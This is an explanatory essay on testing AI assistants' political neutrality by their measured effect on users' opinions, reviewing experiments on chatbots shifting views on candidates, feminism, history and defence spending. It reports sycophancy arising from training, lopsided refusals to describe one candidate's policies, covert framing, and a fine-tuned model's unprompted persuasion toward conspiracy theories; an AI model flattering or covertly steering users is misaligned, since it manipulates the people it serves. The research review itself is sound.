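# Judging the political neutrality of AI assistants by their effect on users' views

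## Three things that could be neutral: the answer, the aim and the effect

People ask political questions of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says on its election page that it monitors bias in its models to keep the responses "politically neutral", as quoted in NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026). An outsider would usually check such a commitment by reading the answers. The alternative is to check whether the people who read them have changed their views.

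Suppose a thousand people ask an assistant whether the minimum wage should rise. They all get the same answer, with one paragraph of reasons in favour and one of about equal length against. Fair-minded people on both sides would accept this answer. Afterwards, the thousand users rate the proposal from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), and their average is three points higher than it would have been if they had never asked. What, if anything, was not neutral?

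Someone who looks at the answer's text will say it was neutral. Someone who looks at its effect on the thousand people will say it favoured a rise, or will at least want to know more. They agree on the facts of the case but use "neutral" for different things. Another common use refers to what the developer meant to do.

An answer has *content neutrality* if its text treats the sides of a dispute even-handedly, which a judge can assess by reading it. Equal length is only a crude sign of this. A minimum-wage answer could give each side 120 words but present one side's best economists and the other's worst slogans. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, lists ways to mislead people using only true statements, including leaving out key facts, choosing examples that favor one side, and casting doubt on one side's sources. Neutrality also depends on the pattern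 across many answers. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, note that a model that refuses political requests from only one side can be biased as a system. They add that because language models are probabilistic, a model could be neutral on average and still lean in a particular reply.

An answer has *effect neutrality* if it leaves the balance of users' views unchanged, under some stated measure of balance. Whether it passes can depend on the measure. The thousand users' average moved by three points, so the answer fails if the measure is the average. But suppose the whole shift came from people who already favoured a rise and now favour it more strongly. The number of people on each side is then unchanged, so the answer passes under a head count.

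Effect neutrality is also different from having no effect. Stray argues that a developer could train a model to have essentially no influence on, say, how people intend to vote, but that this would be a mistake. He says the model would learn to oppose every change of mind, including changes for good reasons, and might hide information or lie to prevent them. On his view, a shift towards one candidate is not by itself evidence of bias, because that depends on why the shift happened. That seems right, so the three points in the minimum-wage case are a reason to examine the answer but don't yet show that it is biased.

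*Aim neutrality* means that nobody intends the answer to favour a side, whatever it says or causes. In a passage that Fisher and colleagues quote, the philosopher John Rawls described neutrality in terms of what the state intends. He thought neutrality of effect was impracticable for a state. A statement of aim can also appear in a conversation with an AI assistant. When a West Virginia voter raised politics with ChatGPT, the reply that NPR printed included an assurance that it should not try to manipulate his views. But Fisher and colleagues hold that outsiders can never fully discern a decision-maker's intent, and such an assurance does little to help them do so.

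The minimum-wage answer is neutral in content and, as far as anyone knows, in aim, but its effect is not neutral if the measure is the average change in readers' views. Suppose instead that the developer wants a higher minimum wage, tests several even-handed drafts on volunteers, and picks the one that moves them three points. The answer and its effect are the same as before, but the aim is no longer neutral. Or suppose the assistant gives four good arguments for a rise and one weak argument against, and readers notice the tilt, discount it and end up with the views they started with. The content then favors a rise, even though the average view hasn't changed.

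Something close to this last variant may occur in practice. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, published a preliminary audit in November 2026 in which 160 ChatGPT users in five states sent the same election questions from their own accounts, both with and without ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Two AI models from different companies rated the partisan slant of every answer on a seven-point scale. With memory on, answers to Democrats moved slightly towards the Democratic side and answers to Republicans slightly towards the Republican side, though the Republican change was not statistically clear on its own. The audit did not measure what users came to think. If their views did follow the slant of the answers they received, the two parties would drift apart while the average across both hardly moved, so a test would need to measure the gap between the parties to detect the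 effect.

### How an assistant comes by its default answer

Because of how developers build assistants, a lean in the content or the effect probably doesn't always come from somebody's aim. The two paragraphs on the minimum wage are a *default answer*, meaning the answer a model produces when nobody has told it to take a side or to persuade. Nobody at the company writes them, and they come out of training that mostly has nothing to do with the minimum wage.

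The developer first trains the model on a very large collection of writing, much of it from the internet, repeatedly adjusting the model so that it gets better at predicting how a passage continues. After this stage, the model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it has no settled way of answering a question.

An assistant's manner of answering comes largely from a second stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer a human rater would prefer, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with that model. This process shapes how long the answers are, whether they set out both sides, how much they hedge and whether they end with a verdict. The raters may have been thinking about helpfulness and clarity,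 but their choices still affect how the assistant handles political questions that none of them saw.

Either stage can introduce a political lean. Fisher and colleagues point to bias, often unintentional and sometimes deliberate, in the training text and among the people involved in the ratings. They also cite research in which people prefer models that reinforce their own views. If raters reward agreement, training is likely to produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. A developer can therefore release an assistant whose answers lean, or lean differently for different people, without intending to influence anyone.

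The default answer also varies. Consumer products add the company's instructions, search tools and memory to the underlying model, and what a user has already disclosed can change the reply a great deal. In the Princeton audit, the judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions that asked for voting advice. Asharq Al-Awsat's *American Study* (2026), a newspaper report in Arabic, describes a Yale University experiment in which about 2,500 people who use chatbots at least weekly held free conversations with four assistants. When users asked for a choice of candidate without revealing their own opinions, only Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, made recommendations with any regularity, in 14% of those conversations. After users had shared their political positions, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The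 Princeton questions were single messages that disclosed little, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A neutrality test built from bare one-line questions may therefore examine answers that many users never get.

### Finding out what an answer did to its readers

Most of the difficulty in the minimum-wage case comes from the words "than it would have been". The three-point difference can't be observed directly, because nobody can watch the same thousand people both ask the question and not ask it.

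Researchers get round this by *random assignment*. They recruit a group of people and let chance decide who receives the answer. Those who don't receive it are the *control group*. Because chance sorted them, the two groups should be similar on average in age, party, income and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If their views then differ by more than luck would explain, the answer made the difference. Comparing people who consult assistants with people who don't wouldn't isolate the answer's effect, because users are younger and younger people may have had different opinions on wages to begin with. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 11% of adults under 50 use chatbots for that purpose, compared with 4% of older adults.

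Suppose that both groups start at an average of 50. The people who read the answer finish at 55. The control group finishes at 52, perhaps because a story about low pay was in the news that week. The answer's *net shift* is the average change among its readers, counted with its direction, beyond the change in the control group:

net shift = (55 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 3 points

Opposite movements cancel in the net shift because direction counts. If half the readers moved up ten points relative to the control group and the other half moved down four, the net shift would also be three, although almost nobody moved by three points.

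Whether three points is a lot depends on how widely people's scores are spread. The *effect size*, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the example gives d = 3 / 25 = 0.12. Researchers can use d to compare results from a 100-point scale with results from a seven-point one, but the same value can describe very different things. In the Princeton audit, answers written with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers written without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. Because this 0.12 describes texts rather than readers' opinions, its match with the 0.12 from the minimum-wage case doesn't show that the two findings are equally large.

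A control group shows how far the answer moved people compared with receiving nothing. But people without an assistant might look the subject up, so researchers can add a *reference source*, a text or process whose effect they compare with the assistant's. It could be an encyclopedia article on the minimum wage, which a third randomly assigned group reads. It could also be a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey before and after studying and discussing an issue with balanced materials. If the encyclopedia article also moves its readers two points towards a rise, most of the assistant's three-point effect looks like what people conclude when they read about the subject. If the article leaves the average where it was, the three points need some other explanation. The comparison is less informative if the reference source itself leans, as an encyclopedia article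 can.

Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can evaluate neutrality of consequences, because outcomes are uncertain. Their doubt is reasonable for large consequences, such as who wins an election or what happens to employment ten years later. It applies much less to the effect of one answer on its readers' opinions, which randomized experiments can measure. Such experiments have already found that assistants can move their users' political views without being told to persuade.

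### How many people ask

How much this matters outside an experiment depends on how many people ask assistants political questions. For the United States in 2026, Princeton CITP gives a range of 8% to 40% of adults who have used AI for election-related information, "depending on how you ask".

The 8% figure comes from Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,273 adults between October 12 and 18, 2026, and asked whether they were using AI chatbots to find information related to that year's elections. The 40% figure comes from a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan civic organisation, with researchers from the Carter Center. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* describes it as two in five Americans having used AI tools to search for election information. Lebanon24's Arabic report *Artificial Intelligence Enters American Ballot Boxes* (2026)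 defines it more precisely as the share who had used AI for at least one election task, up from 28% earlier. It also reports that 25% had used chatbots to learn about candidates for Congress or governor, up from 14% two weeks before, and that only about 22% had much confidence that AI could give impartial information about candidates.

So the higher figure covers any of several tasks, and "AI tools" is a broader term than "chatbots". Some respondents may have been thinking of the AI summaries above search results, which 65% of Americans see at least sometimes, according to Princeton CITP. Polls that worded the question differently got different results. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of adults used chatbots to get news. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics,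 and the remaining 40% or so did so at least occasionally or were unsure. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), a May poll of registered voters, found that 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. Pew's 8% is probably the safest figure for deliberate use of a chatbot about the election, but it is surely too low for contact with AI-written political text of any kind.

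These people mostly want the sort of answer given in the minimum-wage case. Among Pew's 8%, 76% were looking for where candidates stand on the issues and 71% were checking things they had heard or read elsewhere. Suggestions for how to vote were wanted by 40%, or about 3% of all adults.

Any estimate of harm depends on whether it uses the 8% or the 40% figure. If all of these users asked about the minimum wage, moved by three points, and never discussed it with anyone else, average opinion among all adults would rise by about a quarter of a point on the lower figure and by 1.2 points on the higher one.

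## Evidence that answers not meant to persuade still move opinion

The three-point shift in the minimum-wage case is invented, but experiments with real assistants have found shifts of similar or smaller size, even though nobody had asked the assistants to persuade. The experiments differ greatly in how even-handed the answers were, and this affects what we can conclude about neutrality from a shift. If an answer favors one side and its readers move toward that side, checking the text would have revealed the problem. Only a shift caused by an even-handed answer would show that checking the text isn't enough.

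It therefore helps to check the exact instructions the researchers gave the model, what the comparison group did instead, and whether anyone judged the text.

### Chatbots with orders to share their opinions

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied 935 registered US voters in May and June 2024, when Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic presidential nominee. Of these, 695 had a five-exchange conversation with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. The other 240, the control group, wrote short answers about the candidates' policies on the economy, healthcare, immigration and foreign affairs. Before and after the task, everyone divided 100 points between Biden and Donald Trump to show how strongly they leaned.

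Among the people who talked to a chatbot, Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. For the paper's headline result, the researchers counted anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as that candidate's voter. By this count, Biden's lead grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. Only 36 people changed category. Of these, 29 moved toward Biden, just over half of them from an exact 50–50 split, and 7 moved toward Trump.

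Both figures compare people only with their own earlier answers, so neither is a net shift. Relative to the control group, the conversations raised Biden's share by 1.7 points with Claude, 1.5 with Llama and 2.3 with GPT-4. These numbers are better for comparison with other experiments. The change in the lead looks larger because it is based on a count of voters, in which even a small move across the 50-point line counts as a whole vote.

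About four-fifths of the control group took part on days when nobody was talking to the chatbots, so the researchers did not randomly assign all the participants together. This weakness probably matters little, because they measured each person's leaning just before and just after the task, leaving only minutes for a news story to affect it.

Most of the movement came from people who didn't initially support Biden. Trump supporters gave Biden 8.1 points before the conversation and 10.6 after it, and neutral participants went from 50 to 54.2. Biden supporters stayed at 93.1. Many of them couldn't go higher because they had already given him all 100 points, but the asymmetry also appears among the people who did move. Among Trump supporters, 58 softened and 15 hardened, while among Biden supporters 23 softened and 21 hardened.

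These conversations shouldn't be treated as neutral, however. Stray writes that the researchers told the models to include their own subjective thoughts, and the published instructions confirm this. Each model had to keep the discussion on a subjective comparison of the two candidates, include "YOUR OWN SUBJECTIVE THOUGHTS" in every response, and keep this instruction secret. Potter and colleagues wanted an engaging conversation and didn't ask for persuasion. But a model given these instructions will produce opinions, so its replies weren't default answers. In one conversation the researchers reproduce, a participant complained that Biden was too passive. Claude replied that Trump's style seemed to have created chaos and division, and that Biden's more measured approach might be what the country needed.

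The researchers also had Claude 3 Opus rate how strongly the chatbot's side of each conversation supported one candidate. All three models' responses favoured Biden, whichever candidate the participant preferred. Llama's leaned most and GPT-4's least, yet GPT-4 had the largest net shift. The differences between the models' shifts are well within the margin of error, so this doesn't show that a subtle slant persuades better. Among the 66 neutral participants, by contrast, the largest move came after talking to Llama, and there was no clear move after GPT-4. Still, the overall result is a reason not to infer the size of an effect from the slant of a text.

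In another part of the study, which comes closer to testing default answers, Potter and colleagues asked 18 models 270 questions about the candidates' policies, ten times each, without requesting opinions. The models declined to describe the negative impacts of Biden's policies 35.6% of the time, compared with 16.9% for Trump's. When they described positive impacts, they wrote an average of 170 words about Biden's policies and 147 about Trump's. So the lean didn't come only from the request for subjective thoughts. But voters didn't read these answers, so they are evidence about the content of the answers and not about their effect on voters' views.

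Potter and colleagues also tried to make two Llama 3.1 models more neutral, using a method called representation engineering. They asked each model to pretend to be a politically independent person in some prompts and a typical Democrat in others, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. They then found the direction in which the activations differed between the two roles, and pushed the activations towards the independent end while the model answered new questions.

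In the examples the researchers printed, the unmodified smaller model agreed that taxes on the rich should rise to provide for the poor, while the modified one answered "Neither". The unmodified model listed positive impacts of Biden's immigration enforcement but refused to do so for Trump's. The modified model gave good and bad points for both, which is more even treatment, although the questions had asked only for the good points. These are only a few sample answers, and the researchers didn't test the modified models on voters, so the evidence doesn't show whether a more neutral text would have removed the shift of about two points.

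### A conversation with no assigned stance

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested a model without asking for its opinions. They asked 616 people in the United Kingdom to rate feminism on an 11-point scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most participants then discussed the question with GPT-4o by voice, for ten minutes on average, before answering it again.

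For one group, the model's instructions covered the topic, a limit on the length of its replies and the need to keep the conversation going, but not which side to take. For two other groups, the model was also told that it supported one of the positions and should maintain it "if tenable". The control group recorded a short spoken statement of their own views, which helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of putting thoughts into words.

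The conversations without an assigned stance moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" relative to the control group. The shift was 0.96 points when the model was instructed to hold that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was instructed to hold the opposite one. Starting scores had a standard deviation of 2.68, so the shift of 0.37 corresponds to an effect size of about 0.14. That estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 points. People who began closer to "too far" moved more.

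This is better evidence about default behaviour than the experiment with Biden and Trump, because the instructions were close to what an ordinary user might supply, but it doesn't show that the conversations were balanced. The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to code the transcripts and checked its work against human coders. The coding recorded techniques such as hedging, praising the user's insight and introducing new evidence, and whether each one strengthened or weakened the user's claim. It didn't score whether the two positions got equal treatment.

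The model may therefore have argued for one side, or it may have presented both sides fairly and one side's case convinced more people. Frantzi and colleagues think the shift reflects a directional tendency in the model, but they allow that coherent, widely accepted arguments for "too far" may be scarcer.

We can't distinguish between these possibilities from the shift alone, as a rough calculation shows. If the effects of the two assigned stances simply added up, an even mixture would move people by (0.96 − 0.38) / 2 = 0.29 points towards "not far enough". This is close to the 0.37 that the researchers found with no assigned stance. Mixed arguments may not work like this in practice, but a conversation split equally between the two stances could plausibly have produced most of the shift.

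There are other reasons for caution. About 29% of the people who passed the first attention check were missing from the analysis. A test of whether dropout rates differed across the four groups gave p = 0.064, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers attribute most of the loss to technical trouble, which is plausible because 107 of the 254 dropouts never opened the conversation software. Some participants may also have given a more progressive answer because it seemed more respectable after a friendly talk about feminism. The study covers only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

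The participants found the conversation about equally persuasive in all three versions, although the measured shifts in their views were quite different. Their sense of having been persuaded was a poor guide to how far their views had moved, which matters for anyone who plans to test neutrality by asking users.

### Accurate summaries compared with Wikipedia

Conversations vary from person to person, so their balance is hard to check. A fixed text is easier to check because everyone in a group reads the same words and a judge can examine all of them. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to establish Ethnic Studies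 departments.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to read accounts from one of four sources: Wikipedia, GPT-4o with its default framing, GPT-4o writing from a liberal perspective, or GPT-4o writing from a conservative perspective. They produced the default framing by asking the model to act as a "historian and teacher", and the liberal and conservative ones by using opinions from survey data. All the accounts were factually accurate. After each one, readers gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice causes. The researchers scored these answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

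| Source of the accounts | Average opinion afterwards | Effect size compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default framing | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Shu and colleagues describe the default result as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, because 3 on their scale meant moderate and 4 meant somewhat liberal. This makes the shift sound bigger than it is, since both averages are near the middle of that interval and a tenth of a point apart.

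The result also weakens when readers are split by ideology. The default accounts had no statistically significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. These groups are smaller than the whole sample, so a small but real effect could easily fail to reach significance in each. But the researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", and it moderately supported "no effect" in all three groups. If the accounts moved readers overall, they should have moved at least one group. The results by group therefore conflict with the overall finding and make it less certain than it looks when reported alone.

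Even if the difference between GPT-4o and Wikipedia is real, we can't tell from it which source moved opinion. The researchers compared the opinions people gave after reading, but had no group that read nothing, so the published averages fit several explanations equally well. If such a group would have averaged 3.47, then Wikipedia had no effect and GPT-4o moved its readers in the liberal direction. If it would have averaged 3.57, then GPT-4o had no effect and Wikipedia moved its readers in the conservative direction. If it would have averaged 3.52, then each source moved its readers by 0.05, in opposite directions.

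So the experiment can show that changing the source changes opinions, but it can't show which source was neutral. The difference between sources is enough for someone who wants to know what will happen as people replace Wikipedia with a chatbot. Calling GPT-4o biased requires a further argument for treating Wikipedia as the standard.

In supplementary analyses, Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, even without the instruction to act as a historian. This makes it more likely that the default accounts leaned than that Wikipedia did, but it also means that the accounts, though accurate, aren't a good example of balanced content. A careful check of their framing might have revealed the lean without measuring readers' opinions.

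### Voter guides built on nonpartisan sources

The closest test of the question uses a chatbot that its makers had tried to keep neutral. Joseph Mernyk, a sociologist at Stanford University, and his colleagues describe it in *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide* (2026). They built it on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American politics. In such a system, software typically looks up the entries relevant to a question and passes them to the language model, which writes its answer from them. The model then relies less on what it learned in training.

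According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, the team's own account, the experiment included 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election cycle. The team preregistered it, recording their plan before they had the results. Some participants used the AI guide, and the others used whatever source of election information they preferred.

People who used the guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. Their choice of candidates also matched their policy preferences more closely.

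Comparing the guide with people's preferred sources is practical because it reflects what they would do without the guide, but it makes the results harder to interpret. A preferred source could be a newspaper, a search engine, a partisan website or another chatbot. If many people in the comparison group used partisan sites, part of the difference in hostility could come from those sites making their readers more hostile, not from any benefit of the guide.

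For effect neutrality, the most interesting result is the closer match between candidates and policy preferences. This seems like a clear benefit, since a voter guide is supposed to help people find the candidate they agree with. But it could occur with a large shift towards one party or with no shift.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 voters plan to vote for a candidate whose policies they would mostly reject, 70 of them for candidate A and 30 for candidate B. A perfectly fair guide corrects half of the mistakes on each side, so 35 people switch from A to B and 15 switch from B to A. B gains 20 votes and A loses 20, which shifts the margin toward B by 40 votes in 1,000, or four percentage points. This is about as large as the change in Biden's lead in the 2024 experiment. If the mistakes had been split evenly, the same guide would have improved the match between votes and policy views just as much without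 changing the lead.

The stronger intention to vote raises a similar difficulty. If a guide encourages one party's supporters more than the other's, it can change the balance of votes without changing anybody's opinion. A test that measured only opinions would miss this. The paper's full title adds that the guide "affects voting intentions", which could suggest that people changed which candidate they favoured, but the matching result in the team's account seems to be about whether they would vote.

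The crucial measure is therefore the difference in candidate choice, including its direction, between people who used the guide and people who didn't. Stanford Impact Labs gives no effect sizes and doesn't report whether choices moved towards one party. The outcomes it does report suggest the guide is useful, but they are compatible with a shift in either direction.

The users' ratings can't fill this gap. If participants in both parties found the guide unbiased, that is evidence that it had no glaring slant. But each person saw only their own conversation, not how the guide treated supporters of the other party. The British participants who talked about feminism also show that how people feel about a conversation can differ greatly from the effect it has on them.

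Another tool of this type may not shift opinion at all. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), a preprint, presents a chatbot that retrieves information about elections and is designed to give balanced answers. The full title adds that such applications "do not change party evaluations". If that's right, people can learn from a chatbot where the parties stand without liking any of them more or less. This contrasts with the experiments that found shifts, but it is convincing evidence of no change only if the study was large enough to detect a small one. Views of whole parties may also be harder to move than views on a single issue, such as when workers should strike.

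The comparison is cleaner when people can read the chatbot's source themselves. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned people either to a chatbot that provides information from California's official voter guide or to the ordinary digital version of the guide. They tested people's knowledge of ballot propositions and, in a later survey wave, asked how they intended to vote. Both groups had access to the same official material, so a difference in voting intentions would come from how the chatbot selects and words that material, or from how much of it people take in. This design avoids much of the trouble with preferred sources, although it can't reveal a lean in the official guide itself.

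### What models achieve when told to persuade

Studies of deliberate persuasion give a sense of how large these shifts are. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,000 Americans talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements in earlier elections. The effects were larger still in the study's Canadian and Polish experiments.

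According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers instructed the chatbots to be positive, respectful and focused on facts. The chatbots strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them, but seemed to have more effect on people who started on the other side.

In the experiment with Biden and Trump, where the models had to share opinions but did not have to persuade, Trump supporters moved 2.5 points towards Biden. This is about two-thirds of the shift found in an experiment on deliberate persuasion, but the two results are not directly comparable. The 2.5-point shift was measured only against people's earlier answers, and the experiments also differed in candidates, models and dates.

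Comparisons within one experiment are safer. GPT-4o without a stance moved views on feminism about two-fifths as far as GPT-4o told to hold the "not far enough" position. Its default historical accounts differed from Wikipedia about half as much as its deliberately liberal ones did. In both cases, the default had a smaller effect than an intentional slant in the same direction, but not a negligible one.

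In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results show what a system can do when someone wants it to persuade, but they are much less informative about the effect of an ordinary answer. Some findings from older models may carry over to larger ones. Frantzi and colleagues cite earlier work by Hackenburg's group, published in *Science* in 2025, as evidence that models of GPT-4o's size or larger have broadly similar persuasive capacity. That similarity doesn't show whether newer models lean in the same direction by default.

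How long the shifts last matters as much as their size. According to a summary of Lin and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. AEI calls such changes durable, which is fair in that some of the effect lasted, but most of it had gone.

The three experiments on chatbots without instructions to persuade all measured shifts straight after the conversation or the reading. If those shifts faded at the same rate, the 0.37 points on feminism would be about 0.12 a month later, which would be very hard to detect. They might also fade faster, since default answers aren't meant to persuade. But regular users may get a similar push again before the effect of the last one has worn off, and none of these experiments followed people through repeated use.

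### Uninstructed answers and balanced answers

The measured shifts come, at best, from answers that the model wasn't told to make persuasive, and such answers aren't necessarily balanced. Only the feminism conversations and the default historical accounts tested content without an instruction to take a side or give an opinion. No independent judges had confirmed that either was balanced, and the evidence on GPT-4o's historical framing suggests that the accounts would have failed such a check. The voter guides have a better claim to balance because of their sources. But a model may still select unevenly from a nonpartisan source, and users' approval isn't an independent check.

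The experiments therefore support the claim that leaving an assistant without political instructions isn't enough to keep it from moving opinion. They don't yet show that an answer can pass a careful check of its text and still move readers towards one side. To test that, independent judges would need to examine the same answers whose effects the researchers measure. The Stanford team's next project includes parts of such a test. Stanford Impact Labs plans to test what voters learn from VoteMate, a nonprofit's ballot assistant, and to run a parallel audit comparing its accuracy and neutrality with those of leading general-purpose models.

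## How an even-handed answer can shift its readers

An answer that looks balanced could still shift its readers' views in several ways. Researchers have observed some of these effects in conversations with AI assistants, while the case for others rests on older research or simple arithmetic.

### Arguments that only some readers have met

Suppose the two paragraphs on the minimum wage are equal in strength as well as length. An argument moves a reader by 5 points if it is new to them, and has no effect if they have seen it before. The case for a rise is new to 80% of readers and the case against is new to only 20%, perhaps because business groups have been advertising against the proposal for months.

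push towards a rise = 0.80 × 5 = 4 points

push against a rise = 0.20 × 5 = 1 point

net shift = 4 − 1 = 3 points

So an answer with nothing wrong in its text can produce a three-point shift. A judge can't find the cause by reading the two paragraphs, because it lies in what the readers already knew. The same answer would shift readers with the opposite history three points the other way.

The average also doesn't show how many readers moved in each direction. If knowing one case doesn't make a reader more or less likely to know the other, 64% of readers find only the case for a rise new and go up by 5 points. Another 4% find only the case against new and go down by 5 points. The remaining 32% end where they started, either because both cases were new to them and cancelled out or because neither case was new.

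Researchers could test this by asking people beforehand which arguments they know, then checking whether the shift comes from those who hadn't heard the case for a rise. If people who already knew both cases shift just as much, novelty doesn't explain the shift.

The existing evidence on AI answers is indirect and comes from chatbots instructed to persuade. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 62 liberal Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for more defence spending. Afterwards, 23 supported more spending than they had before. The researchers describe these people as having either debated with the chatbot or learned something new from it, such as the military's role in technological innovation. That fits the novelty explanation, but it doesn't show whether the arguments persuaded people because they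 were new or because they were good.

### Stronger arguments for one side

An answer can give one side better arguments without giving it more words. Suppose every argument is new to every reader, but the case for a rise moves readers by 6 points and the case against moves them 3 points back. The net shift is again 3 points. This time, a judge who knew the economics could find the cause in the text, but would have to assess how convincing each argument is, which is much harder than counting words.

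There is good evidence that a model can argue one side of a question better than the other. In the voice experiment on feminism, Frantzi and colleagues coded how GPT-4o defended the two positions they assigned to it. It introduced outside facts, statistics or examples in 98% of conversations when defending "not far enough" and 88% when defending "too far". It changed the subject to avoid a user's argument in 55% of the "too far" conversations, about twice as often as in the "not far enough" ones.

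The difference was largest when users disagreed with the model's assigned position. The model engaged with their reasons in 82.7% of conversations when it defended "not far enough", but in 24.5% when it defended "too far".

A model with this habit will probably also write a better paragraph for its stronger side when someone asks for both sides. This is an inference, since Frantzi and colleagues didn't study two-sided answers. Their coding is also descriptive, so it can't establish that the extra evidence caused the larger shift towards "not far enough".

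### Framing, emphasis and order

*Framing* means choosing which aspect of an issue to put forward. An accurate answer can treat the minimum wage as a question of whether full-time workers can pay their rent, or of what it costs a small shop to hire someone. Emphasis works on a smaller scale, for instance when an answer opens with one fact and puts another in a subordinate clause. The experiment with historical accounts is the clearest evidence that framing matters in AI-written text. GPT-4o's liberal and conservative framings left readers with different opinions, even though all the accounts were accurate.

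Models also frame things when nobody has asked them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) measured how often they do this in 6,000 simulated conversations. The study turned 40 popular Reddit posts into opening questions about politics, marketing, mental health and general knowledge. A language model then played users with 15 styles of response, such as argumentative or emotional. Five models replied, both with minimal instructions and with an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. One of the five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled all the replies, including its own, using a list of 40 persuasion techniques.

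Without the instruction to persuade, the models still used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The most common were logical appeal, in 68.9% of replies, and framing, in 34.3%. Among popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, only 63.4% contained a technique, with logical appeal in 22.6% and framing in about 5%. When the researchers told the models to persuade, framing rose by 18.4 percentage points. Prompts for the user to reflect, which had been among the more common techniques, almost disappeared.

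The finding that almost every reply used persuasion mostly reflects how broad the list of techniques is. Even a perfectly balanced answer on the minimum wage would contain logical appeals, one for each side. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message containing one of these techniques isn't necessarily persuasive. They had no human readers and didn't record which political side a technique favoured. The audit therefore shows that framing could often tilt a model's answer, but not that it does.

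A developer can also unintentionally change how often a model argues. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on simulated users who had expressed doubt about a claim. After further training on truthful arguments about harmless topics, the rate of the model's unprompted attempts to persuade users of conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%. For controversial claims, the rate barely changed, from 78% to 77%.

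That high starting rate is odd, because Chang and colleagues describe the original model's typical reply as balanced. The rate may be high because the scoring treats any answer that presents the side the user rejects as an attempt to persuade. If so, counting "persuasion attempts" would penalise some answers that would score well on a content check.

Wise and colleagues tested whether framing changes people's views. They asked 336 Americans how defence spending should change, on a scale from 1 (cut substantially) to 8 (raise substantially). Participants then exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot and answered again. The three chatbots in the study drew on the same accurate budget facts. Two appealed to fiscal responsibility without naming it, one to argue for lower spending and the other for higher spending. The researchers told the third to stay neutral, ask balanced questions and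 avoid persuading anyone.

Support for defence spending fell by 0.44 points with the first chatbot and rose by 0.18 with the second. Wise and colleagues conclude that framing alone can influence people. But they also instructed both framed chatbots to "persuasively convince the user", so the experiment doesn't isolate framing. It does show that a chatbot can covertly shift people's views using accurate information.

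The neutral chatbot matters more here because it was instructed to do what a content standard would require. Its users moved 0.25 points towards lower spending, a change statistically indistinguishable from the effect of the chatbot arguing for cuts. This result is too weak to show that a balanced conversation had a lopsided effect, because the experiment had no group without a conversation and the shift among the neutral chatbot's users wasn't statistically significant on its own.

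The published numbers don't fit together well either. Of the 122 people who talked to the neutral chatbot, 24 raised their rating and 17 lowered it. For the average rating to fall by 0.25, those 17 people would have had to lower theirs by more than three points on average, which is inconsistent with the spread of scores the paper reports.

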